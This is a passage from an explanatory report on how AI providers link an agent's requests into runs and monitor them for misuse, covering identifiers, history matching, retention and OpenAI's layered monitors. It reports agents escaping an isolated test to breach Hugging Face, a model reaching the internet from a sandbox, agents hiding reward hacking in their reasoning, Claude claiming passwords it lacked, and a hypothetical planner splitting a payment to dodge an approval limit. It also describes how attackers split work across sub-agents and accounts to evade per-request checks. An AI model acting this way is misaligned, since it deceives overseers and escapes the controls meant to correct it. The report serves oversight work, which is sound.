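### Conversation state kept by the provider

Requests are easiest to link when the provider stores the conversation. If the harness sends the previous reply's identifier with each request, OpenAI could reconstruct the chain by following the identifiers back from the last request to the first. Two requests can continue from the same earlier reply, so a chain may branch.

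OpenAI's conversation objects last longer because the 30-day limit on stored responses doesn't apply to their contents. Customers can reuse a conversation across devices and jobs, so it may cover more than one run. If the wholesaler kept one conversation per supplier, OpenAI would find months of invoices in each one.

This method fails when the provider has nothing stored. Parallel, which sells web research through an OpenAI-compatible API, warns that the previous reply's identifier can't retrieve an earlier turn under zero data retention. Short time limits cause a similar problem. Anthropic's message threads expire after five minutes without a request, and the company deletes them within an hour of their last use, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). If the clerk took ten minutes to approve the $7,400 payment, the planner's thread would expire between requests 10 and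 11, and the harness would have to start a new one.

Even if she approved it at once, the sub-agent would have its own conversation. Provider A would find the 15 pairs among the planner's six requests and the 3 pairs among the sub-agent's three, but it would miss the 18 pairs that connect the planner to the sub-agent. A provider-hosted session includes those too. Anthropic's *List Session Threads* describes a command that returns a session's main thread first, followed by the child threads in the order they started.

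OpenAI already uses links between requests in a safety system. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes automated checks on whether an agent is following its user's instructions. For requests to its Responses API, OpenAI can identify later parts of a conversation and block them if the customer uses at least one of three features:

- persisted reasoning, which carries the model's reasoning from earlier turns into later ones
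- WebSockets, which keep a connection open between requests
- OpenAI's own compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter encrypted item

Without any of these, OpenAI can send the customer an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. The system doesn't cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions API. Two similar agents could therefore get different protection because their developers preserve context in different ways.

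OpenAI's descriptions of the coverage also differ. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says the system monitors API requests that use one of the three features, while the developer guide says it also monitors Responses API requests that use none of them. An overseer who relies on these alerts should ask OpenAI which description is current.

### Identifiers the customer sends

The identifiers that providers currently request for safety purposes represent people or companies. OpenAI's goes in the `safety_identifier` field, which replaced the older `user` field, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI doesn't carry the identifier over between APIs or sessions, so customers have to send it separately for each one.

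The simpler of Anthropic's two options is `metadata.user_id`, an opaque string that Anthropic may use to help detect abuse and that mustn't contain a name, email address or phone number. The newer option, the user profile, launched in October 2026. The customer registers an end user, or a company to which it resells access, and receives a profile identifier. It then sends this identifier in the `anthropic-user-profile-id` header with the requests it makes for that person or company.

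Customers have a reason to send these identifiers: with them, OpenAI can cut off one user instead of the whole organisation. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it cuts off users temporarily for suspicious cybersecurity activity, after human review and warnings. It can also limit a single identifier under zero data retention, which suggests that it can count each user's suspicious requests without keeping the text of those requests.

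These identifiers are too broad to reconstruct a run because they group requests from many runs together. Suppose the wholesaler processes forty invoices in a day, each in a separate run of nine requests to provider A, and sends the clerk's identifier with every request. Provider A then has 360 requests under one identifier, which form 64,620 pairs. In only 1,440 of these pairs, or about 2%, do both requests come from the same run.

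A shared run identifier would fix this. If the harness generated a new random string for each invoice, provider A could find all 36 pairs and keep the 40 invoices separate. The method fails if a developer forgets to pass the string to a new sub-agent, or if the harness reuses the string for the next invoice.

The wholesaler could put the run's string in the end-user field. That field doesn't always identify a person, since OpenAI lets customers send a session ID for people who haven't logged in. But using a new value for every run would undermine the field's purpose, because blocking one value wouldn't stop the same person from starting another run. Providers would do better to offer a separate field for runs.

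### Matching histories

When the customer sends no useful identifier, a provider can look for requests that continue earlier ones. It can do this because a harness normally sends the whole history each time. Provider A could proceed as follows:

1. After each request, compute a fingerprint of the input and the model's reply, meaning a short code that changes if any of the text changes.
2. When a new request arrives, compute the same kind of fingerprint for its history up to each earlier reply.
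3. Compare these fingerprints with the stored ones from the same account.
4. If one matches, link the new request to the earlier one, and repeat to build a chain.

Request 5, for instance, begins with request 1 and its reply, followed by the text of the invoice, so Provider A could link the two requests. It would need to keep the fingerprints but not necessarily the text, although a customer with zero data retention might object to it keeping either.

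Anthropic already makes a similar comparison, but to hinder unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. Claude's replies can include thinking blocks, encrypted records of the model's reasoning that the harness sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages still match those that produced the block, and returns an error if they don't. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

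Anthropic doesn't say that it uses this check to link requests into runs. The check could still make history matching more reliable, since it encourages customers to leave earlier messages unchanged. But customers can have the API drop the affected thinking blocks instead of returning an error. The API then accepts the edited history, and an exact match would fail.

Plenty of ordinary software edits an agent's message history. Pydantic, which publishes a toolkit for building agents, warns developers that the toolkit's history processors can cause errors because the messages no longer match what OpenAI returned. The same problem occurs when a harness shortens a long run by replacing old messages with a summary. Anthropic thinks this shortening is probably the most common reason customers will have to adapt to its check.

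Provider A can match full histories to find one chain of six requests and one of three in the invoice agent's run. This links 15 + 3 = 18 of the 36 pairs of requests, or 50%. If the harness shortens the planner's history after its fourth turn, requests 11 and 12 no longer begin with the contents of the earlier ones, so the chain of six splits into chains of four and two. Provider A then links only 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 pairs, or 28%.

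How well a provider can link requests after an agent's history is shortened depends on who shortens it. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item, and OpenAI says the customer can drop everything before it. Matching requests by the text they share would then fail, but OpenAI created the item and says it can recognise continuations that use it. OpenAI has no such marker if the customer's own program writes the summary.

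The 50% figure is also a poor measure of how much of the work provider A can read. Request 12 contains the planner's entire history, so someone who finds it can read all the planner's earlier steps without linking any requests. The missing pairs matter more. If the sub-agent accepted a fraudster's bank details, the planner's history would include the sub-agent's report that the details matched, but not the supplier's file that the sub-agent had checked. Shortening the history makes this worse because it breaks the chain between requests and removes earlier text from the later ones.

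### Tool-call identifiers

Each tool call in a reply has its own identifier, which the harness returns with the tool's result so the model can match the result to the call. This practice is documented, but the use of identifiers to link requests is inferred. Provider A would record each identifier when the model produces the call, then look for it in later requests. In the invoice run, request 11 would include the identifier of the payment call from the reply to request 10.

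A shared identifier can link requests that history matching misses. Anthropic's compaction feature can summarise older turns and keep recent ones word for word. If the wholesaler's harness did the same, the payment call and its identifier would survive in request 11, and Provider A could rejoin the planner's two shorter chains and get back to 18 pairs. If the harness instead summarised everything, noting that the payment went through, the identifier would be lost.

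The supplier check shows the limits of this method. The planner's call in request 6 has an identifier, and the sub-agent's report returns under that identifier in request 10. But the sub-agent starts a new conversation in request 7, which doesn't include the identifier unless the wholesaler's developers chose to pass it along. Passing it along would be easy, because the harness has the identifier when it starts the sub-agent, but Provider A would also need to know where to look for it.

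### Trace headers passed between services

Many companies already use identifiers to follow one task through several programs. The first program creates a random trace identifier and includes it in its calls to other programs, in a header, which is a small labelled field sent alongside the main content. Each program that receives a call copies the identifier into its own calls. Engineers can then search for the identifier to see every step and how long it took.

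For the invoice agent, the harness would create one identifier when the invoice arrives and send it with all twelve requests. Provider A could then link its nine requests without comparing any text. If provider B recorded the same header, it could link the three scanned pages, which otherwise share no history.

Anthropic introduced a related feature in October 2026, an OpenTelemetry export that can send records of API requests to the customer's monitoring system. These records can come from both the customer's software and the API itself. The release notes describe the feature as a way for customers to trace requests, and don't mention Anthropic using trace headers to link runs for its own monitoring.

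A provider that tried to link requests by their trace identifiers would depend on how customers set up their tracing. If the harness starts a new trace for every request, provider A gets nine identifiers, and no two requests share one. A long pause can also split a run, because the program that resumes work after the clerk's approval may not have saved the old identifier. A single trace can cover several runs, for example if the wholesaler processes a whole night's invoices as one job.

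### Grouping by account, time and content

The remaining method is to estimate which requests belong together. Provider A could take all requests made from one account and API key within a short period, then look for unusual details that appear in more than one. The supplier's name and bank details appear in the invoice text in request 5 and again in request 7, where the sub-agent receives them. The sub-agent's report also reappears in the planner's next request. Together, these matches are strong evidence that the two histories belong to the same run.

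The documented versions of this method are much cruder. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue after a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. This groups requests by organisation and time, but the grouped requests could come from one agent run or hundreds.

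Estimates work poorly when an agent does the same job many times, as business agents often do. Two invoices from the same supplier may share a name, an address and bank details, and may arrive within seconds of each other. The shared instructions don't help distinguish the runs, because every run contains them. Provider A would need something more distinctive, such as an invoice number. It could also improve its estimates by first linking requests into chains with tool-call identifiers or history matching, so that it only has to guess which chains belong together.

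All these methods work best when customers cooperate, because a customer that doesn't want its requests linked can change or withhold most of the information the methods use.

### When links are wrong

A method that finds more pairs may also link unrelated requests, so it isn't necessarily better. On the day with forty invoices, 63,180 of the 64,620 possible pairs join requests from different runs. A method that linked just 1% of those would make about 632 false links. Even if it also found 95% of the 1,440 true pairs, nearly a third of its links would be wrong.

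Errors multiply if the provider chains links, so that when request X is linked to Y and Y to Z, all three count as one run. A single false link between two invoices then merges them and creates 81 false pairs (9 × 9). An error rate of 0.1% would produce about 63 false links. If these were scattered at random, they would merge nearly all forty invoices into one apparent run.

An overseer might see one agent make forty payments in that merged run and conclude that it was out of control. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring several signals to agree before it joins two chains, and by recording why it made each link so that an investigator can undo it. The standard of evidence should also depend on the use. A few false links do little harm in a study of average run length, but they could cause an innocent person to lose access. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual safety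 identifier after fully blocking it for a high-confidence violation.

Exact methods can also mislead a provider. Suppose the network fails after request 10 and the harness resends it. The model may produce a second call to pay $7,400, and provider A would see two payment calls with identical histories. If the first reply never reached the wholesaler, only one payment went out. Provider A could correctly link both requests to the same run and still wrongly conclude that there were two payments.

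Gateways can also cause errors by sending requests from the same run through different accounts without the customer knowing. *AI Gateway*, a user's post on Vercel's community forum, reports that the gateway copied Anthropic's `metadata.user_id` into OpenAI's safety identifier. When the string was longer than 64 characters, OpenAI rejected the request, and the gateway retried it with its own OpenAI credentials. The customer saw a normal reply, but the request had moved to a different account. This is one user's account of a software fault, so it may not be common.

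### The privacy cost of identifiers that last

An identifier that stays the same for years lets a provider connect everything a person does through a customer's product. For the clerk, that could include payments, questions about a colleague and a late-night request for help with a personal letter. Together, these requests could reveal a great deal about her even if each one reveals little.

Hashing a user's email address hides it but doesn't make the user anonymous. The same hashing method always turns the same address into the same code, so anyone who knows or guesses the address can compute the code and look for it. If two unrelated customers both sent a plain hash of the address, the provider could tell that the same person used both products. Customers can prevent this by using a random identifier, or by adding a secret to the address before hashing it. Vercel lets customers use either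 a random identifier or a hash of their internal user ID.

User profiles can also contain personal details. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists fields for the person's real name, their country, the date they joined, and hashes of their email and name. Anthropic requires none of these, so a customer can register a profile with almost no personal information. If the customer does fill them in, Anthropic receives details about someone who may not know that Anthropic is involved.

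A random identifier for each run reveals far less about users than a persistent identifier does. It connects the nine requests about one invoice, but doesn't connect them to the next invoice or show which clerk was working. It also correctly links far more pairs of requests than history matching does, so providers can get better at reconstructing runs without collecting more personal data. The argument for persistent identifiers is strongest when someone spreads misuse over many runs, because a new identifier for each run would hide the pattern.

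### Who could link across providers

The full invoice run has twelve requests, which form 66 pairs. A run identifier lets provider A find all 36 pairs among its own nine requests. Provider B's three requests form 3 more. The remaining 27 pairs each connect a request at provider A with one at provider B, so neither company can find them alone, however good its methods are.

The wholesaler can find all 66 from its own traces, though an outside overseer then has to trust them.

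A gateway could do the same if all twelve requests passed through it. If the requests carried a run identifier, it could link them without comparing their content. Otherwise, it could match text in provider B's replies to requests 2 to 4 with the same text in request 5 to provider A. A cloud company that hosted both models could also make this comparison if it kept the text and its terms allowed this use. Neither would see the whole run if the wholesaler sent some of its requests by another route.

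The providers could also compare records directly if the harness sent both the same random run identifier. An investigator could then ask each company what it held under that identifier. Neither provider would have to show the other the wholesaler's invoices, because the identifier reveals nothing about the content. The investigator would still need legal authority or each company's permission, and would have to know which providers to ask. Provider A couldn't point the investigator to provider B, because it doesn't know that B was involved.

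Without a shared identifier, the providers could exchange fingerprints of text, but this would work badly. Provider B returns three pages, and the wholesaler's tool probably joins them and cleans up the formatting before sending them to provider A, so an exact fingerprint would no longer match. Looser matching might find the connection, but it would require the providers to share more information about their customers' text and would produce more false links.

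A shared identifier for the clerk would be easier to introduce, since both OpenAI and Anthropic already accept identifiers for end users. If the wholesaler sent both companies the same string, they could connect her requests across providers. They could also connect everything else she did through either company's models, which is far more than an investigation into one payment requires.

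## Detecting misuse and malfunction spread over many requests

After linking related requests, a provider still has to determine whether anything is wrong with them. A large provider handles far more requests than its staff could read, so it uses automated checks to select a few for human review. These checks usually run in stages, starting with ones that use little compute and cover nearly all requests. Later checks use more compute and take more context into account.

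### From a single request to an investigation

Providers start by running classifiers on each request separately, and can block a request before a reply reaches the customer. This works well when the harm is in the text, such as a request for malware. When an agent makes a series of requests, checking a late one also covers most of the history before it, but not work in other histories, such as the sub-agent's supplier check.

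At the next stage, the provider adds up what each account does over time, as OpenAI does when it counts an organisation's high-risk requests. It can then catch someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version works, or an account whose traffic suddenly changes. This works less well when a gateway's account carries requests from thousands of unrelated users, or when one attacker controls thousands of accounts.

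Counting requests can't show what they were for, so a provider can also have a model summarise each conversation and then compare the summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case where this could help. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fabricated news websites. A request to rewrite one article looks like ordinary editing. But the agency had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which becomes obvious only when someone compares the requests.

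Summaries leave out detail, and they can repeat a user's false explanation. If an attacker presents a break-in as an authorised security test, the summary may well describe it as one. This stage also depends on someone keeping the text for a while, which is one reason Anthropic retains data from its most capable models.

In the last stage, people investigate by reading the records and looking for evidence elsewhere. For those same models, only a small set of approved Anthropic reviewers can read retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

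Providers sometimes investigate because of a tip from outside. Anthropic removed an account that produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic had been receiving the account's requests, but it first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

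### Why most early flags are false

Harmful runs are probably rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider's customers complete 10 million agent runs, of which 100 are harmful. A first check catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check keeps 95% of the true flags and rejects 99% of the false ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the numbers work:

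| Runs remaining | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

If the provider blocked every run that the first check flagged, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless runs to stop 90 harmful ones. Investigating every flagged run for an hour would take one person about five years of full-time work. The second check cuts this to about 186 hours but misses four or five more harmful runs.

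The second check can only do this well if it uses new information, such as the account's history, other requests from the same run, or an answer from the customer. A security company testing its client's network and a criminal attacking that network may send nearly identical requests. If the second check has only the same text as the first, it will probably make many of the same mistakes.

A provider that can't link requests also starts with more false alarms. If each run contains nine requests and the provider checks them separately, the same 0.1% error rate produces about 90,000 false flags instead of 10,000. The provider gets nine chances to catch each harmful run, but the extra chances help little if every request looks harmless by itself.

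The results also depend on how common harm is. If only 10 of the 10 million runs were harmful, the same two checks would leave about 9 harmful runs and about 100 harmless ones flagged. An overseer who hears that a classifier is "99.9% accurate" should therefore ask how many of the runs it flags are harmful, and how the provider estimates the number of harmful runs it misses.

### Misuse, stolen keys and agents that go too far

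A flag may mean that the customer or one of its users is misusing the model, that someone has stolen the customer's key, or that the agent has exceeded its instructions. Each requires different evidence to confirm, and the provider may not know at first which one has occurred.

When the customer is responsible, the harm may depend on facts about its business that never appear in the requests. Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played most of the people users could meet, producing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Users paid to keep the conversations going, and the operators hired real people for video calls, which helped convince users that the other profiles were genuine. The system prompt read like one for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic reports that the deception and the charges "were not visible from inside any exchange". Even a very good classifier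 checking each message would therefore have found little.

The wrongdoer can also be a single end user of an honest customer's product. The safety identifiers described earlier let the provider count that person's requests separately.

Requests made with a stolen API key appear to come from the legitimate customer who owns it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks. In another, criminals used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

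The best clue is often a change in how the account is used. If the wholesaler's key had been used only to process invoices and was then used to scan other companies' networks, the provider would have good reason to suspect theft. The same requests might not stand out on a security company's account. The key's owner can often resolve the question quickly by checking whether its own systems sent the requests.

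An agent can exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm. Suppose the planner learned that payments above $5,000 have to wait for the clerk, and it split the $7,400 invoice into payments of $4,000 and $3,400. The planner's history would show the invoice and both calls, so provider A could notice the split from a single request. But if the limit is only in the wholesaler's program, provider A may not know that the split avoided a safeguard. The supplier might also have agreed to be paid in two instalments. Provider A needs to know the wholesaler's rules in this case, rather than link more requests.

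### Two attacks from 2025

Two attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025 show different ways a provider can fail to notice misuse. Both attackers used Claude Code, where Anthropic can see whole sessions.

In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described the first, a data extortion campaign. One criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

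Much of the evidence was in the text Anthropic received. The attacker had written a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code used as context for every interaction. In it, the attacker claimed that the work was authorised security testing, but also included detailed attack methods and a system for choosing targets. An investigator who read the file alongside the ransom notes would have had little doubt about the purpose of the work.

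Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method only after it had banned the accounts. This suggests that its existing checks weren't good at recognising the pattern, even when the relevant text was available to them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the campaign or how many of the break-ins happened before then.

The second case was harder to detect from individual requests. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and assigned them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators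 claimed to work for security companies. Software outside the model combined the results and decided when to move to the next phase.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the attack. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no human could have kept up by hand. Anthropic estimates from this activity that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

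After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them. So connecting the activity took time even in the company's own product. Anthropic doesn't say when the attacks began, so it's unclear how long they went unnoticed.

The transcripts were also unreliable evidence of what the attackers had achieved. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator who believed these claims would have overestimated the damage. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, but it couldn't see what those teams did without Claude.

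### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Campaigns to copy a model through unauthorised distillation leave different evidence, because the harm lies almost entirely in the number and pattern of requests. Each request may be a normal coding task or a question about data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless alone, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

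In that February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had reported further campaigns, from seven Chinese labs in all. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts shows how little a count for each account may reveal:

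| Campaign and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages are rough, and some accounts may have been very busy. But an ordinary coding agent can make hundreds of requests on one task, so none of these figures would look alarming for a single account. Attackers can hide a pattern by spreading work across accounts, disguising its purpose and mixing it with ordinary traffic.

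Anthropic therefore looked for signs that the accounts belonged together. In DeepSeek's February campaign, it found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced other campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies reported seeing the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. When it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second.

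Early detection is possible, since Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the proxy networks behind such campaigns also sent traffic through cloud platforms, and on some of these, such as Amazon Bedrock, the model provider can't see any prompts or outputs. Anthropic's counts may therefore be too low.

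According to Anthropic, some of the requests also came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which secretly forwarded them to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One request came from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau and thought they were using DeepSeek. A provider that found this request could easily misidentify its source, because the account holder, the company that forwarded the request and the person who wrote it were all different.

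### How far outsiders can check these accounts

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from Anthropic, which chose what to publish. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the claims in the September report can't be verified. A single social media post is weak evidence, but the complaint is partly right, because outsiders can't inspect the requests, count the accounts or test how Anthropic attributed them.

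How much they can check varies by report. The November 2025 espionage report names no victims and lists no internet addresses or other technical traces that security teams could look for in their own records. The September 2026 report lists such traces for several cases. Some of its findings also have outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft had already published its own account of a method that a Russian espionage group used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

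The copying claims need particular care because Anthropic is accusing its competitors and using the cases to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as allegations and raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic says that distillation is a common and legitimate training method, and bases its case on fraudulent accounts, breaches of its terms and the alleged purpose of the traffic. Anthropic observed the account counts directly, but it is harder to establish from API traffic what the labs did with Claude's answers afterwards. Some requests may contain evidence of this. SenseTime, for instance, allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

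These reports show what successful detection looks like, but not how much misuse Anthropic misses. They cover only operations that it found, and Anthropic says it chose the September cases because they were notable rather than typical.

### What OpenAI can see of its own agents

OpenAI can see much more of the agents it runs internally. It has their complete transcripts, can connect one stage of work to the next, and controls the computers and networks they use. In October 2026, it described a four-layer monitoring system that uses all of this. The table is based on NDTV Profit's account of the system. The last column is an inference about what a provider would lack if it monitored a customer's agent the same way.

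| Layer | What OpenAI does with its own agents | What would be missing for a customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Light classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Little, if the provider runs the model |
| 1 | A reviewer model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Rules and events that the customer didn't include |
| 2 | An investigating agent reads the available transcripts and reconstructs what happened | Requests that the provider didn't keep or can't link |
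| 3 | Further automated checks compare the transcript with network logs and other system records | The customer's logs |

OpenAI sets the first layer to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that this layer doesn't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, it does so because it is still assessing whether the first layer can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

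A random sample like this is useful for discovering blind spots but catches few individual cases. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, the first check missed 10 harmful ones. Sampling 5% of the unflagged runs would add about 500,000 reviews and find an average of 0.5 of the 10 missed runs.

Some of OpenAI's riskiest work skips the first layer and goes straight to the reviewer model. This includes its employees' use of Codex and its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent shortens its history. The second check is useful because shortening can remove evidence that a later check would need.

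OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

#### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI expanded this system after an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of cybersecurity skills, its agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the access to records it needed to monitor those agents closely, but it wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on that test. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use and advanced training.

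OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents.

The replay is good evidence that the records contained enough warning signs and that the new system can recognise them. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI built it after studying this one, and an unfamiliar attack would be harder to detect. The replay also can't show whether staff would have understood the alert and acted on it in time. OpenAI ran the test itself and, as Diario TI points out, has not published any independent validation.

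A real case from September is stronger evidence on some of these points. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. However, this is only one case, and nobody knows how many others the monitors missed.

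METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found several vulnerabilities, according to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

Even complete transcripts can mislead if a model learns to hide its actions. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their reward system while concealing this in their written reasoning. If training penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example. This removes one incentive to hide but doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest. That is one reason to compare it with network logs.

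#### Extending the system to customers

OpenAI has adapted parts of this system for customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Internally, a serious alert goes to OpenAI's own security and training staff, usually within 15 minutes. But for customers' agents, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its human reviewers. It pauses the conversation where it can, as described earlier, and business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams.

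This arrangement protects customers' privacy and leaves the decision to people who can check the agent's permissions and the logs. If the wholesaler's agent split an invoice to avoid the $5,000 limit, someone at the wholesaler could confirm it in minutes. It works less well when the wholesaler hasn't set up the alerts or has nobody on duty to read them. And if the customer is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse.

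## Deciding who keeps the data that monitoring needs

A monitoring system that compares an agent's requests with one another needs the text of many of them, so someone has to store that text for a while. The provider can store it, or no one does. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced a third arrangement, in which the customer stores the text and software automatically searches it for signs of misuse. OpenAI is also testing a fourth, which would hide the text from OpenAI even while its model processes it.

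### Retention by the provider

Anthropic requires data retention for its Covered Models, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. It keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. In its list of these models, Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum.

The rule mainly affected organisations that had zero data retention. Anthropic lets them turn retention on for one workspace, a subdivision of the account, and keep zero retention in the others. In Microsoft Foundry, they need a separate Azure subscription to do the same. A company can therefore have a month of records for one agent and none for another, so an overseer needs to know which workspace an agent uses.

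Keeping the data gives the provider the most ways to investigate. It can compare accounts, have an approved reviewer read a flagged conversation, and check last month's traffic for a kind of attack it has just learned about. But a slow campaign can outlast a 30-day retention period. If Anthropic first noticed one on day 45, it could already have deleted the requests from the first two weeks, except any it had flagged.

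### Zero data retention with checks on single requests

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no text after processing it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises eligible API customers that its staff won't review their content.

The name "zero data retention" is slightly misleading, because both OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible examples and has staff review them. According to Anthropic's help page on zero data retention, Anthropic may store content where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers and excludes beta products from the arrangement.

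The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare the planner's requests with the sub-agent's, with last week's invoices or with another account.

Stored classifier results can fill part of this gap. Suppose an attacker sends 300 versions of a forbidden request and the classifier flags 40 of them. The provider can count those flags without keeping any of the text. If all 300 score just below the threshold, there are no flags to count, and the provider can see the pattern only if it also kept the scores. An overseer should therefore ask whether a provider stores scores or only flags.

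### Monitoring on storage that the customer controls

Customer-held monitoring separates possession of the text from the job of searching it. Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian news report, and Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describe most of the process:

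1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account, along with its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logs.
2. As requests arrive, the service writes encrypted safety records to that storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The records can include prompts, outputs and the model's reasoning.
3. Automated software searches the records for patterns that extend over several requests.
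4. If the software finds one, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts.
5. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

The software looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also flag an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. These scans are slower than the real-time checks on each request, which EFS customers also keep.

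Anthropic's announcement emphasised that flags go directly to the customer. Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models told Metz that the company also gets an alert, although it can't open the related data. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that only the customer knows about a flag.

The customer may also have less access to the stored records than it expects. Exame reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. This may be because the records can contain the model's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from people who would copy its models. The wholesaler's security team might therefore receive a transcript identifier and need its own logs to find out what the planner did.

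OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, follows the same principle. The customer can keep the content on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets a safety signal consisting of a category and a severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account.

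### Confidential computing

In all these arrangements, the text is readable on the provider's or a cloud company's machines while the model processes it. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It runs the model in an isolated part of the hardware, where the company operating the machine can't look at the memory. A typical design works like this:

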